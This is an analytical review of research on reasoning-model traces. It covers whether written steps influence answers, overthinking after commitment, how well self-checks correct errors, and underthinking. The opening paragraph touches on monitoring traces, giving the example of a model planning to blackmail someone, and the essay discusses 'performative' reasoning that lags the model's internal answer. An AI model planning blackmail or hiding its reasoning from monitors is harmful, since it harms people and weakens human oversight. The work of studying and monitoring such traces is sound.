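A step that reads like a turning point may have had no effect on the model's decision. This is a problem for a developer who wants to explain the decision or reward the steps that led to it. Monitoring often doesn't require identifying which steps mattered. For example, a monitor can detect a plan to blackmail someone as long as the plan appears in the text.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted a wrong step into traces that had led to correct answers and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B-IT gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu conclude that a trace gives a monitor no signal on easy tasks, because the model's answers do not depend on the written steps, and that on hard tasks errors spread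 before a monitor can step in.

The evidence doesn't fully support either half. A model that ignores an inserted mistake may still use the rest of the trace, especially since models may treat inserted sentences differently from their own. Models also make more mistakes on hard tasks even when no error is inserted. In one group of BIG-Bench Hard continuations that a keyword rule had counted as following the error, two human annotators judged that 40% had ignored it. When a model does follow a written error, a monitor could catch it by reading the trace before anyone acts on the answer.

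For failed answers, a trained critic could reduce the number of rollouts needed for resampling by ranking the steps of many traces, so that developers resample only the top few. For correct answers, the critics' rankings are too inaccurate to save many rollouts. Developers who suspect a hidden influence would do better to change the input, such as by removing a hint or swapping a name, and compare many traces from each version. A 30% fall in the use of "Wait" is easy to see across hundreds of traces, as is a shift in the reasons a model gives for rejecting candidates.

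## How much of a trace comes after the answer is settled?

A trace can contain long stretches where no step matters much because the model has already reached its final answer. Writing much more reasoning than the answer needs is called overthinking. Researchers measure it by finding the commitment point, the earliest step at which the model would already give its final answer, and counting the text after it. The result depends heavily on how they find that point.

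### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (December 2024) gave the first detailed account of overthinking. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3. Its 901-token response contained 13 solutions, meaning stretches of text that each state an answer. The first took 39 tokens and was right. In later ones, the model counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, and redid the sum in binary and in Roman numerals.

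Their measure, outcome efficiency, is the average share of a response that the model needs to reach its first right answer:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 \frac{f_1}{t_1} + c_2 \frac{f_2}{t_2} + \dots + c_N \frac{f_N}{t_N}\right)$$

A response's efficiency is the share of its tokens written up to the first right answer, or 0 if it contains no right answer. For 2 + 3, that is 39 of 901 tokens, or 4.3%. On three sets of school and competition mathematics problems, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 42% and 52%. Both models wrote more solutions for easy competition problems than for hard ones, although their responses to hard problems were longer.

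The score reflects both wordiness and ability, because a response that never reaches a right answer scores zero. It also doesn't distinguish responses that keep the right answer from those that find it and then abandon it.

The first solution was right in more than 92% of the responses that contained a right answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that later solutions add little. But in up to 8% of those responses, the first right answer came in a later solution. That is a sizeable share for models that scored 93% to 97% on these tests.

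### Three ways to find the commitment point

Researchers can measure outcome efficiency only when they know the right answer. A more general method is to make the model give a trial answer after every step and find the first one that matches its final answer. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues did this in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) with five open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The models wrote 41–52% of their tokens after the first match.

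Besides undervaluing plans, as all forced answers do, trial answers can match the final answer too early. Suppose a model's trial answers to a multiple-choice question are A, C, B, B, C and C, and its final answer is C. The first match comes at step 2, with four of the six steps still to come. But the answer stays at C only from step 5, which leaves one step. These are two different definitions of the commitment point:

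$$k_{\text{first}} = \min\{k : a_k = a_{\text{final}}\}, \qquad k_{\text{stable}} = \min\{k : a_j = a_{\text{final}} \text{ for all } j \ge k\}$$

Here $a_k$ is the trial answer after step $k$. Min and colleagues use the first definition, which never gives a later point than the second. Their 41–52% is therefore an upper limit on the share of text written after the trial answers stopped changing.

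Some early matches with the final answer will be luck. If a model guessed independently among four options at every step, at least one of its first five guesses would match its final answer 76% of the time ($1 - 0.75^5$). Real trial answers aren't independent, but asking for them more often creates more chances for an accidental match.

Even a run of identical trial answers is weak evidence that the answer is settled. When a model first gave the same trial answer three times in a row, that answer was wrong 64% of the time, on average across the five models. In about 55% of those cases, the full trace later reached the right answer.

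The second method gives the text so far to a different model and asks it for the answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* compares this with the model's own trial answers, using 1,880 traces that ended correctly. It looks for the fewest opening steps needed to produce the right answer and calls the rest redundant. Depending on the model and test, 61% to 93% of steps were redundant when the models answered for themselves, compared with 31% to 60% when GPT-4o-mini answered from the same text. For Qwen3-30B on MATH-500, the figures were 91% and 31%, so GPT-4o-mini needed much of the text that Qwen3 could do without.

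The amount of redundant text differs greatly between two of DeepSeek-R1's traces. One problem gives the domain of log *x*² as *x* < *a* or *x* > *b* and asks for *a* + *b*. In the first of 86 steps, R1 works out that *x* can be anything except zero, so *a* and *b* are both zero. In the other 85, it derives this again and considers which base the logarithm has and whether the notation could be read another way. On a harder problem about converting between number bases, R1 wrote 45 steps, and the judge couldn't give the right answer until it had read all of them.

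In a third trace, about seating people around a circular table, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, needed only the first of 141 steps. But that step only sets up the calculation, so the judge must have finished the problem itself or already known the answer. The paper counts 99% of the trace as redundant, but that figure depends more on what GPT-4o-mini could do than on when R1 had its answer.

The model's own trial answers have a similar problem. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, a single step was enough to settle the answer in at least half of the traces. The paper has no trial answers from before the first step, so its results don't show whether that step helped or the model could have answered without it.

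The third method, used in *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is to search the text for the first sentence that states the model's final answer. To exclude numbers that match by coincidence, the method counts a sentence only if its wording signals a conclusion or the next sentence's wording signals a check. In tests of four models on mathematics problems, nearly 45% of the reasoning came after this point.

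They also checked whether models change the first complete answer they write. For the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 on MATH-500, the first answer matched the final one 96% of the time. But a model may have an answer well before writing it, and then this method puts the commitment point too late. If the search finds no suitable sentence, the method places the point at the end of the trace and counts no text as redundant.

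In the base-16 trace, the model did change its first answer. This method would put the commitment point at sentence 41, where 19 bits first appears, but continuations reliably ended in that answer only from sentence 73 onward. Between those sentences, the model could still have reached a different answer, even though the text looks like repetition.

| What marks the commitment point | Study | Models and problems | Share of text after it |
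|---|---|---|---|
| Model's trial answer matches its final answer | Min and colleagues | Five models, mathematics and science | 41–52% of tokens |
| Model's trial answer is right | *How Much Thinking is Enough?* | Four models, GSM8K and MATH-500, correct traces only | 61–93% of steps |
| GPT-4o-mini's answer is right | *How Much Thinking is Enough?* | The same traces | 31–60% of steps |
| Text first states the final answer | Chang and colleagues | Four models, six sets of mathematics problems | nearly 45% of tokens |

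The first two rows use nearly the same method, and the difference between them probably comes mostly from the problems. Min and colleagues included AIME and olympiad problems, which are much harder than GSM8K. Within MATH-500, the redundant share for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 fell from 73% on the easiest level to 46% on the hardest, so a single percentage can't describe how much even one model overthinks.

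### Reading the answer before the text states it

A model's activations can reveal an answer that it hasn't written yet. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that use the activations for the text so far to predict which of four options the model will finally choose. They compared the probes with forced answers and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text. The monitor could report that the text didn't yet point to an answer, so it had less reason than GPT-4o-mini to solve the question itself.

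They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions require recall, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start, well before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Difficulty also depends on the model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1, even the MMLU probe started near chance.

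Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe of R1's activations gave its eventual choice over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The experiment measures only a difference in timing between the activations and the text, not the pretence that the word "performative" suggests.

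To summarise that difference, they compare how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor changes over a trace. The average gap between the two rates was 0.42 for R1 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA. The benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.44 on MMLU and 0.23 on GPQA. A probe that starts with high accuracy has little room to improve, so a large gap on MMLU partly repeats the finding that the probe could read the answer from the beginning.

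The paper's abstract also states that backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but the measured difference is smaller than that suggests. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces, compared with 4.5% in the others. R1 therefore expresses doubt more often when it is less certain, but it also does so when the probe detects almost no uncertainty.

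Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same timing gap at every step, across nine models and seven tests, in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's activations at a given layer into probabilities for the next token, and counted a model as committed when the right answer's probability was above 0.3. On 62% of steps, this measure agreed with whether the text had already stated the answer. In 58% of the mismatches they recorded, the probability barely moved during the step. They call these steps confabulated and interpret them as text written after the model has committed.

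In a closer analysis of 314 cases with such steps, the committed answer never changed during any of them. This result is partly built in, because they had selected these steps for how little the probability changed, so it is weaker evidence of waste than it seems. They also report that 85% of confabulated steps occurred without what they call premature convergence, where the model commits at least two steps before the text states the answer. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that these steps typically follow an early commitment. Since the measure tracks the right answer, a model that has settled on a wrong one counts as undecided.

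The better evidence is that replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that the models didn't need that text to reach their answers, whether or not they had already settled on them.

### When more reasoning loses a right answer

The extra text discussed so far wastes computation at worst. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish this verbose overthinking from harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer but then ends with a wrong one. They made the model give a trial answer before the first line of each trace and after every later one. They counted a trace as harmful if any trial answer was right but the final answer was wrong.

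The main tests used five models that reason about images as well as text. Of the samples in which a model had a correct trial answer at some point, 11% ended with a wrong answer on multiple-choice questions and 24% on questions with free-form answers. In one case, a model worked out that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

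A judge model attributed most of these losses to misread images or faulty logic. Calculation errors were not the most common cause for any combination of model and test.

They also tested two models on text alone. The table gives percentages of all questions:

| Model | Test | Right without reasoning | Right after full trace | Right at some point, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 22.1 |
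| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 20.3 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 33.3 |

Caldarella and colleagues point out that stopping at the first right answer would raise Qwen3's accuracy on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9%. The second figure is the sum of the last two columns, so it isn't separate evidence. It also can't be achieved in practice, because stopping a model at its first right answer requires already knowing the answer.

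Luck is a bigger problem here than in the earlier studies. Suppose that when Qwen3 answers a four-option GPQA question without reasoning, it either knows the answer or picks an option at random. A score of 37% would then mean that it knows the answer to 16% of the questions and guesses another 21% correctly. If it later reasons to a wrong answer on one of those lucky guesses, the study counts this as harmful overthinking, even though the model never knew the answer. Qwen3's GPQA traces average about 126 lines, so there are many more chances for a lucky match.

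Caldarella and colleagues argue that random matches should be more common with multiple-choice questions, yet the loss rate was higher for free-form ones. This is reasonable, but the two formats contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. The AIME results are harder to attribute to chance because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but the 33% is a rough estimate based on only 30 problems.

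They also found that the chance of still having the right answer fell to about 20% after roughly 100 further steps. Traces in the image tests averaged fewer than 50 lines, so this figure describes unusually long ones. Those probably come from questions the models found hard, so the figure doesn't mean that models usually lose their right answers.

### Is the later text wasted?

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* explains overthinking mathematically as a result of training that rewards a correct final answer and ignores length. In its simplified setting, a problem needs $K$ successful moves, each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the model can stop at any time. According to the paper's theorem, no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal.

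The theorem is wrong as stated. A model that keeps trying until it has $K$ successes and then stops will always earn the reward, after an average of $K/p$ attempts. With $K = 3$ and $p = 1/2$, that is six attempts. The proof constructs a strategy that continues until it has enough successes, which contradicts its conclusion.

A weaker version of the argument holds. The six-attempt strategy requires the model to recognise when it has solved the problem. If it can't, every further attempt slightly raises its chance of success, and a reward that ignores length never penalises the extra text. The argument also assumes that more work can't undo earlier progress, which doesn't fit the cases where models abandon a right answer as they keep reasoning.

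The main difficulty with calling the later text waste is that a model may not be able to identify a correct answer when it produces one. Researchers find the commitment point by looking back from the final answer or by comparing trial answers with a known solution, and neither is available while the model is writing. Even if an answer stays the same for the rest of a trace, the model may not have had good evidence for it when it first appeared.

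Wrong answers can be just as stable as right ones. For the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1, Chang and colleagues found that the text after the first statement of the final answer made up 39.8% of the reasoning when the answer was right and 42.5% when it was wrong. A probe can also show high confidence in an answer that the model later changes. Boppana and colleagues gave R1 a multiple-choice question about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2, but at step 38 R1 took the difference between the versions into account and corrected its answer.

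Later text might therefore be worth writing even if it rarely changes the answer. The distilled R1 changed 4% of its first answers on MATH-500. This would raise its accuracy by four percentage points if every change corrected a mistake, but not at all if half the changes were corrections and half replaced right answers with wrong ones. Chang and colleagues report how often the answer changed but not how many changes were corrections, so the gain in accuracy can't be worked out from their figure.

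The extra text also lowers accuracy when response length is limited. Chang and colleagues limited the same model to 8,192 tokens and examined the traces that hit the limit before the reasoning ended. In 23% of these, the right answer had already appeared, and an average of 61% of the trace came after it. Some of those matches may be accidental, but in the others the model had found the right answer and ran out of tokens before giving it.

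## Do the model's checks correct its mistakes?

Much of what a model writes after its first answer is checking, so the value of that text depends partly on how often a check corrects a wrong answer. A global check tests a whole candidate answer, as when the model in the base-16 trace compares 19 bits with 20. A local check tests a recent step, such as one sum in the decimal conversion, usually before the model has an answer. Local checks seem to correct mistakes more often than global ones, though most checks of either kind change nothing.

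### Checks of a whole answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied global checks in eight open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 traces from each model on five sets of competition mathematics problems. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, listed every line that states an answer or leaves only a trivial last step, such as taking a remainder. The judge only has to identify the quantity the problem asks for, not solve the problem.

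They call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection, and sort reflections by what happened to the answer:

| Earlier answer | Next answer | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

In the base-16 trace, the change from 20 bits to 19 is corrective, and the second decimal conversion is confirmatory. Across the eight models, over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones usually made up less than 2%.

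Those shares make checking look less useful than it is. A reflection can correct an answer only if the answer is wrong, and most first answers were right. Models also repeat themselves after a correction. If a model corrects a wrong answer and then restates the right one four times, only one of the five reflections counts as corrective, even though checking fixed the mistake.

Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers avoids this problem. Averaged over the five test sets, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, depending on the model. According to the paper, the text after the first answer makes up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, but the token counts in its appendix give about 15% to 41%.

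The results behind these averages differ widely between test sets. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, and the last column gives the range of gains across all eight models.

| Test set | Candidate answers per trace | Tokens after the first answer | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain, all eight models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 3,450 (27%) | 89.6% | 90.0% | −1.2 to 2.1 |
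| AIME 2025 | 3.0 | 3,558 (23%) | 85.8% | 86.2% | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| AMC | 5.0 | 3,267 (35%) | 96.4% | 95.8% | −2.1 to 2.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 4.9 | 3,100 (32%) | 78.4% | 82.6% | 3.4 to 8.6 |
| MATH-500 | 6.3 | 2,194 (49%) | 95.2% | 98.4% | 2.6 to 5.6 |

The share of wrong answers fell from 4.8% to 1.6% on MATH-500, but only from 10.4% to 10.0% on AIME 2024. The conclusion that reflections rarely help therefore fits AIME much better than MATH-500.

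However, some of the gain on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench may come from extraction errors. AIME answers are whole numbers, which are easy to extract, but the other two sets include expressions, which the judge could copy in a form that the grading program doesn't recognise. If this happened to a correct first answer, it would look like a mistake that the model later corrected. Four people reviewed 426 extracted candidates and judged about 94% of them correct, so the error rate of about 6% is larger than most of the gains. The reviewers saw only the lines that the judge had picked out, so they couldn't tell how many candidates it missed.

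### More checking on easier problems

R1-0528 wrote about twice as many candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 as on the much harder AIME problems. Five of the other seven models also wrote more candidate answers on MATH-500. Mistral's Magistral-Small showed the largest difference, with 9.3 on MATH-500 and about 4 on AIME. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to problem difficulty. But all eight models wrote fewer tokens after the first answer on MATH-500 than on either AIME set. Checking an easy answer takes little text, so a model can do it many times and still write less.

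The amount of checking on easy problems also differs greatly between models. On 50 grade-school problems from GSM8K, Li and colleagues labelled 56% of the tokens from Qwen3-32B (with reasoning mode on) as Verify, compared with 8% of those from DeepSeek-R1. On olympiad problems, the share was about 10% for both models.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, measured reflection differently, by having GPT-5 mark every line in which a model comments on its own reasoning to check, criticise or revise it. Such lines often made up about a third of a trace or more, and each of their four models had its highest share on MATH-500. Two of the four, gpt-oss-20b and the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1, were the exceptions in the earlier study, where they wrote fewer candidate answers on MATH-500 than on AIME. Whether these two models check more on easier problems therefore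 depends on whether one counts reflective lines or candidate answers.

### Checks of a recent step

Lee and colleagues found an average of 19.1 local checks and 6.1 checks of the final answer per trace in their ReasoningFlow graphs. In one chemistry trace, the model first gives the mass of an OCH<sub>2</sub>CH<sub>3</sub> group as 31. It then recalculates the mass as 45, with 16 for the oxygen and 29 for the rest, and uses 45 to reach its answer.

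When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, a judge model rated 84% of the corrected steps as right, compared with 64% of the originals. The corrected steps also led to a correct final answer more often (20% versus 5%). This is good evidence that local corrections improve the reasoning, although most of the steps the models corrected were already right by the judge's standard. The judge assessed whether a step follows from the earlier ones it builds on, so it could accept a step that follows from a misread problem.

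Most local checks don't lead to a correction. Long and colleagues separated rechecks of earlier results from changes of strategy, and found that rechecks made up 40% to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflective lines. About 85% to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. At the same rates, the 19 local checks in Lee and colleagues' traces would include roughly one to three corrections. The estimate is rough because the models differ and Long and colleagues' rechecks may include checks of a finished answer.

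Even so, up to 15% of rechecks found an error, while the share of reflections on whole answers that were corrective was mostly below 2%. A mistake in the previous line is probably easier to find than one made hundreds of lines earlier.

### How accurate is written doubt?

Models often comment on a step without redoing it, with remarks such as "Looks good" or "I am not sure". Lee and colleagues compared these remarks with the judge's ratings for three reasoning models on AIME and graduate-level science questions:

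| Model's remark about the step | Steps rated correct |
|---|---|
| Positive | 78% |
| Uncertain | 66% |
| Negative | 46% |

The judge was given only the earlier steps that each step built on, so the later remark couldn't influence its rating. Written doubt is still a poor filter. A monitor that discarded every step the model rejected would lose almost as many right steps as wrong ones, and it would keep the 22% of approved steps that were wrong or relied on an earlier error.

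### Why checks miss errors

One possible reason is that models judge their own work too generously. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer each mathematics problem four times. When the answers disagreed, a checker received one solution for each different answer and was told that at most one could be right. For each solution, it had to quote the facts used, check the conditions the method requires and give a verdict. The checker was either the model that had written the solutions or gpt-oss-120b.

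The table gives the percentage of solutions that each checker accepted. JEEBench contains questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Problems | Wrong solutions, own model | Wrong solutions, gpt-oss-120b | Right solutions, own model | Right solutions, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.5 | 1.8 | 57.0 | 86.7 |
| MATH-500 | 43.3 | 5.2 | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| JEEBench | 42.5 | 0.5 | 44.6 | 25.0 |

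The value of a check depends on the ratio between its two acceptance rates:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

$\Lambda$ is the factor by which a checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is right. On GSM8K, $\Lambda$ was 1.6 when models checked their own solutions and 47.5 when gpt-oss-120b checked them. If a solution has a 50% chance of being right, acceptance by the model that wrote it raises that chance to about 61%, and acceptance by gpt-oss-120b raises it to about 98%.

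This difference determined whether checking helped. An answer that appeared once in four attempts was right 9.7% of the time, and one that appeared three times was right 77.8% of the time. Choosing the answer that appeared once over the one that appeared three times is therefore justified only if $\Lambda$ exceeds 32. Compared with a majority vote, using the models' verdicts on their own solutions lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.3 points, while using gpt-oss-120b's verdicts raised it by 3.5 to 5.9 points.

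The models often looked at the right evidence and misread it. In one problem, Sara earns nothing for her first four lawn mowings. The checker quoted that condition exactly, then accepted a solution that paid her for every mowing.

But the experiment doesn't show that models are biased towards their own work, because the independent checker differed from the three small models in other ways. It was much larger, came from a different family and was trained to reason. Having the small models check one another's solutions would help to distinguish bias towards their own work from weakness at checking. The checks were also made in separate requests, and a reasoning model may behave differently when it checks its work within a trace.

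Checks can also fail because they are shallow. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* distinguishes reviewing earlier work from finding the cause of an error or changing strategy. After a first answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ mostly reviewed their earlier work, often by repeating the same reasoning. R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and replaced three right answers with wrong ones.

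Deeper reflection occurred occasionally. In one trace, the model detects that a quadrilateral with an area of 288 can't fit inside a triangle with an area of 81. It determines that the triangle's coordinates were only for drawing the figure and starts again without them.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* tests whether prompting models to reflect more helps them correct their mistakes. It takes 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cuts each trace after the first wrong answer. It then prompts the model to find the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy, with examples of how to do so. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69%).

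That success rate applies only to answers already known to be wrong, and a plain second attempt might also have fixed some of them. In normal use, the prompt would apply to right answers too. With 90% of first answers right, the prompt would lower overall accuracy if it made more than about 8% of those right answers wrong. The paper also finds more effective self-monitoring in MiniMax-M2, a newer model, so these results may not describe recent models well.

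Training on corrections didn't make small models better at correcting their mistakes. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on five versions of a dataset, with corrections in 0% to 100% of the traces. The chance that a right answer followed a wrong one stayed at 5% to 6% for Llama and 4% to 5% for Qwen, with no upward trend. After reinforcement learning, two other models improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points on their first answers, while the contribution of later reflection rose by at most 0.3 points.

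### Irrelevant text reduces checking

Text unrelated to the problem can also affect whether a model checks its answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problems alone and after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. On MATH-500, the extract shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning up to its first answer by 12% and its reasoning after that answer by 36%.

The traces might have been shorter only because the model had reasoned differently from the start. To test this, the researchers took traces written with the Shakespeare extract in the prompt, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of the extract. The reasoning ended within those tokens 21% of the time with no extract, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. The share of continuations containing "But" fell from 46% with no extract to 20% with the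 longest. The earlier reasoning was the same each time, so the added text must have caused the difference.

The added extract also raised the model's stated confidence. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating near the end of these traces, Qwen3-32B gave its highest rating 41% of the time without the extract and 85% of the time with the longest version.

They then added a sentence telling the model to check everything again, using traces written with the extract for 400 olympiad problems:

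| Model | Original answer | Forced check, extract kept | Forced check, extract removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The Gemma results suggest that an extra check can correct mistakes and that irrelevant text makes the check less effective. Qwen's gains are only about three and six problems, so they could be due to chance.

In a separate test of Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, the extract lowered accuracy mainly on medium and hard problems. Fewer checks may therefore do little harm on easy problems, but the extract could also have disrupted the reasoning in other ways.

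### When a check is worth its cost

Checking is most clearly redundant when a model repeatedly confirms an easy answer by the same method. Qwen3-32B's long checks of grade-school answers and Magistral-Small's nine candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 probably include many of these repeats. Cutting such text would save much less on grade-school problems for R1, which writes less of it.

On the 2024 AIME problems, by contrast, between about 10% and 48% of the models' first answers were wrong, so there were many mistakes to find. The checks changed accuracy very little because they rarely led to a net correction, and better checks could still improve it a lot. Removing the existing checks would save tokens but wouldn't correct more mistakes. The case for local checks is stronger, because correcting an error early can keep later steps from building on it.

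A useful check will still leave most answers unchanged if most answers are right. Let $e$ be the share of first answers that are wrong, $f$ the share of those that checking fixes, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is:

$$\Delta = e f - (1 - e)\,s$$

With $e = 5\%$, $f = 2/3$ and $s = 0$, checking changes nothing in about 97% of traces but cuts the error rate from 5% to 1.7%. The model can't identify the other 3% in advance, so it has to run the check in every trace. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with the extra computation.

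A check that confirms an answer can also justify more confidence in it, but only if the check would probably have rejected a wrong answer. Repeating the same calculation often doesn't meet that condition. In the base-16 trace, the model could have multiplied five by four any number of times without discovering that the leading zero doesn't count. Converting the number to decimal exposed the mistake because it was a different method.

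## Do models abandon good approaches too early?

A model can leave a promising approach before working it out, which is the opposite fault to repeatedly checking an answer it already has. An approach here is a stretch of the trace that follows one idea for solving the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named this fault underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* and argued that it significantly limits reasoning models on hard problems.

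### More switching in wrong answers

Wang and colleagues studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on the hardest MATH500 problems, graduate-level science questions and AIME. They read some of QwQ's responses and listed expressions that signal a change of approach, such as "Alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these expressions in every response and classify each one as a real change or only a habit of style. They divided the responses into separate approaches at the real changes.

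On AIME 2024, wrong answers contained 418% more switches than right ones and 225% more tokens, so the models also switched more often per token in wrong answers. In two ordinary models, right and wrong answers were about equally long.

Hard problems could produce this pattern even if switching did no harm. On MATH500, the models tried more approaches on harder problems, and these averages don't compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

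### Were the abandoned approaches any good?

A model could also switch approaches often because it doesn't understand the problem and none of its ideas would work. To distinguish this from underthinking, Wang and colleagues had two distilled R1 models judge each approach. The judges received the problem, the text of the approach and the correct answer, and rated their confidence that they could solve the problem that way. If either judge gave the top rating of 2, the approach counted as correct.

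By this standard, over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct approach, often near the start. The underthinking score measures how much of the response came after it:

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{c_1}{t_1} + \frac{c_2}{t_2} + \dots + \frac{c_N}{t_N}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of wrong answers, $t_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $c_i$ is the number of those tokens up to the end of the first correct approach. If a response has no correct approach, $c_i$ equals $t_i$ and the response scores 0, because Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of understanding.

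In the paper's main example, QwQ tried 25 approaches to one problem and ended with a guess. The first approach, based on the fact that two equations describe ellipses, ended after 411 of the 7,681 tokens, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. On AIME 2024, QwQ's average score was 0.65 and R1's was 0.37, but R1 had the higher score on the other two tests despite being more accurate. R1 solved 22 of the 30 AIME problems (73.3%), so its score there is based on only eight wrong answers.

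The judges' error rate is high enough to undermine the 70% figure. When Wang and colleagues tested them on 90 approaches, the judges correctly labeled 82.9% of the correct ones and 81.8% of the wrong ones. If their errors were independent, a response with six wrong approaches would have a 70% chance ($1 - 0.818^6$) of containing at least one labeled correct. Errors within a response probably aren't independent, which would lower that chance. Random errors also wouldn't explain why the correct approaches cluster near the start. But an early approach often contains only a setup with no mistake yet, which a judge that has the answer may readily accept.

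The error rate could also be higher than the test suggests, because all 90 test approaches were the last in their responses. A model usually states an answer there, which the judge can compare with the correct one, but an abandoned approach often has no answer to compare.

Even an accurate judge couldn't settle whether models abandon good approaches too early, because a model can start correctly and still be unable to finish. QwQ would still have had most of the algebra to do after recognising the ellipses, and it might have failed. The score also excludes traces with correct answers. If models abandon good approaches just as often in those traces, abandonment can't explain why the others fail.

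### Making models switch less

Changing how often a model switches is a better test of cause than counting switches. Wang and colleagues did this with a switching penalty, which makes words such as "alternatively" less likely near the start of an approach. Before a model draws a token, it gives every token $v$ a score $z_{t,v}$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The penalty changes some of these scores:

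$$\hat z_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v} - \alpha & \text{if } v \text{ is a switching word and } t < \Psi + \beta \\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the current position, $\Psi$ is the position where the current approach began, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\beta$ is its duration. Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$ tokens after trying several combinations on older AIME problems. Subtracting 3 divides a word's odds by about 20, so a switching word with a 50% chance would drop to about 5%. The penalty ends 600 tokens after the approach began.

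The table shows the results, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model and test | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Switching words, no penalty | Switching words, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
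| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in all five rows, but the largest gain came where switching fell least. QwQ gained 5.8 points on AIME with 14% fewer switching words, while R1 gained one point with 59% fewer. This makes it harder to attribute the gains to reduced switching alone. But the models had different amounts of room to improve, so underthinking could still be the cause.

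*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested the penalty on four models. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by 2.9, 2.1 and 0.4 points for three of them and fell by 3.8 points for Qwen3-8B. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so the fall means nine fewer correct answers. Chance could explain both the rises and the fall.

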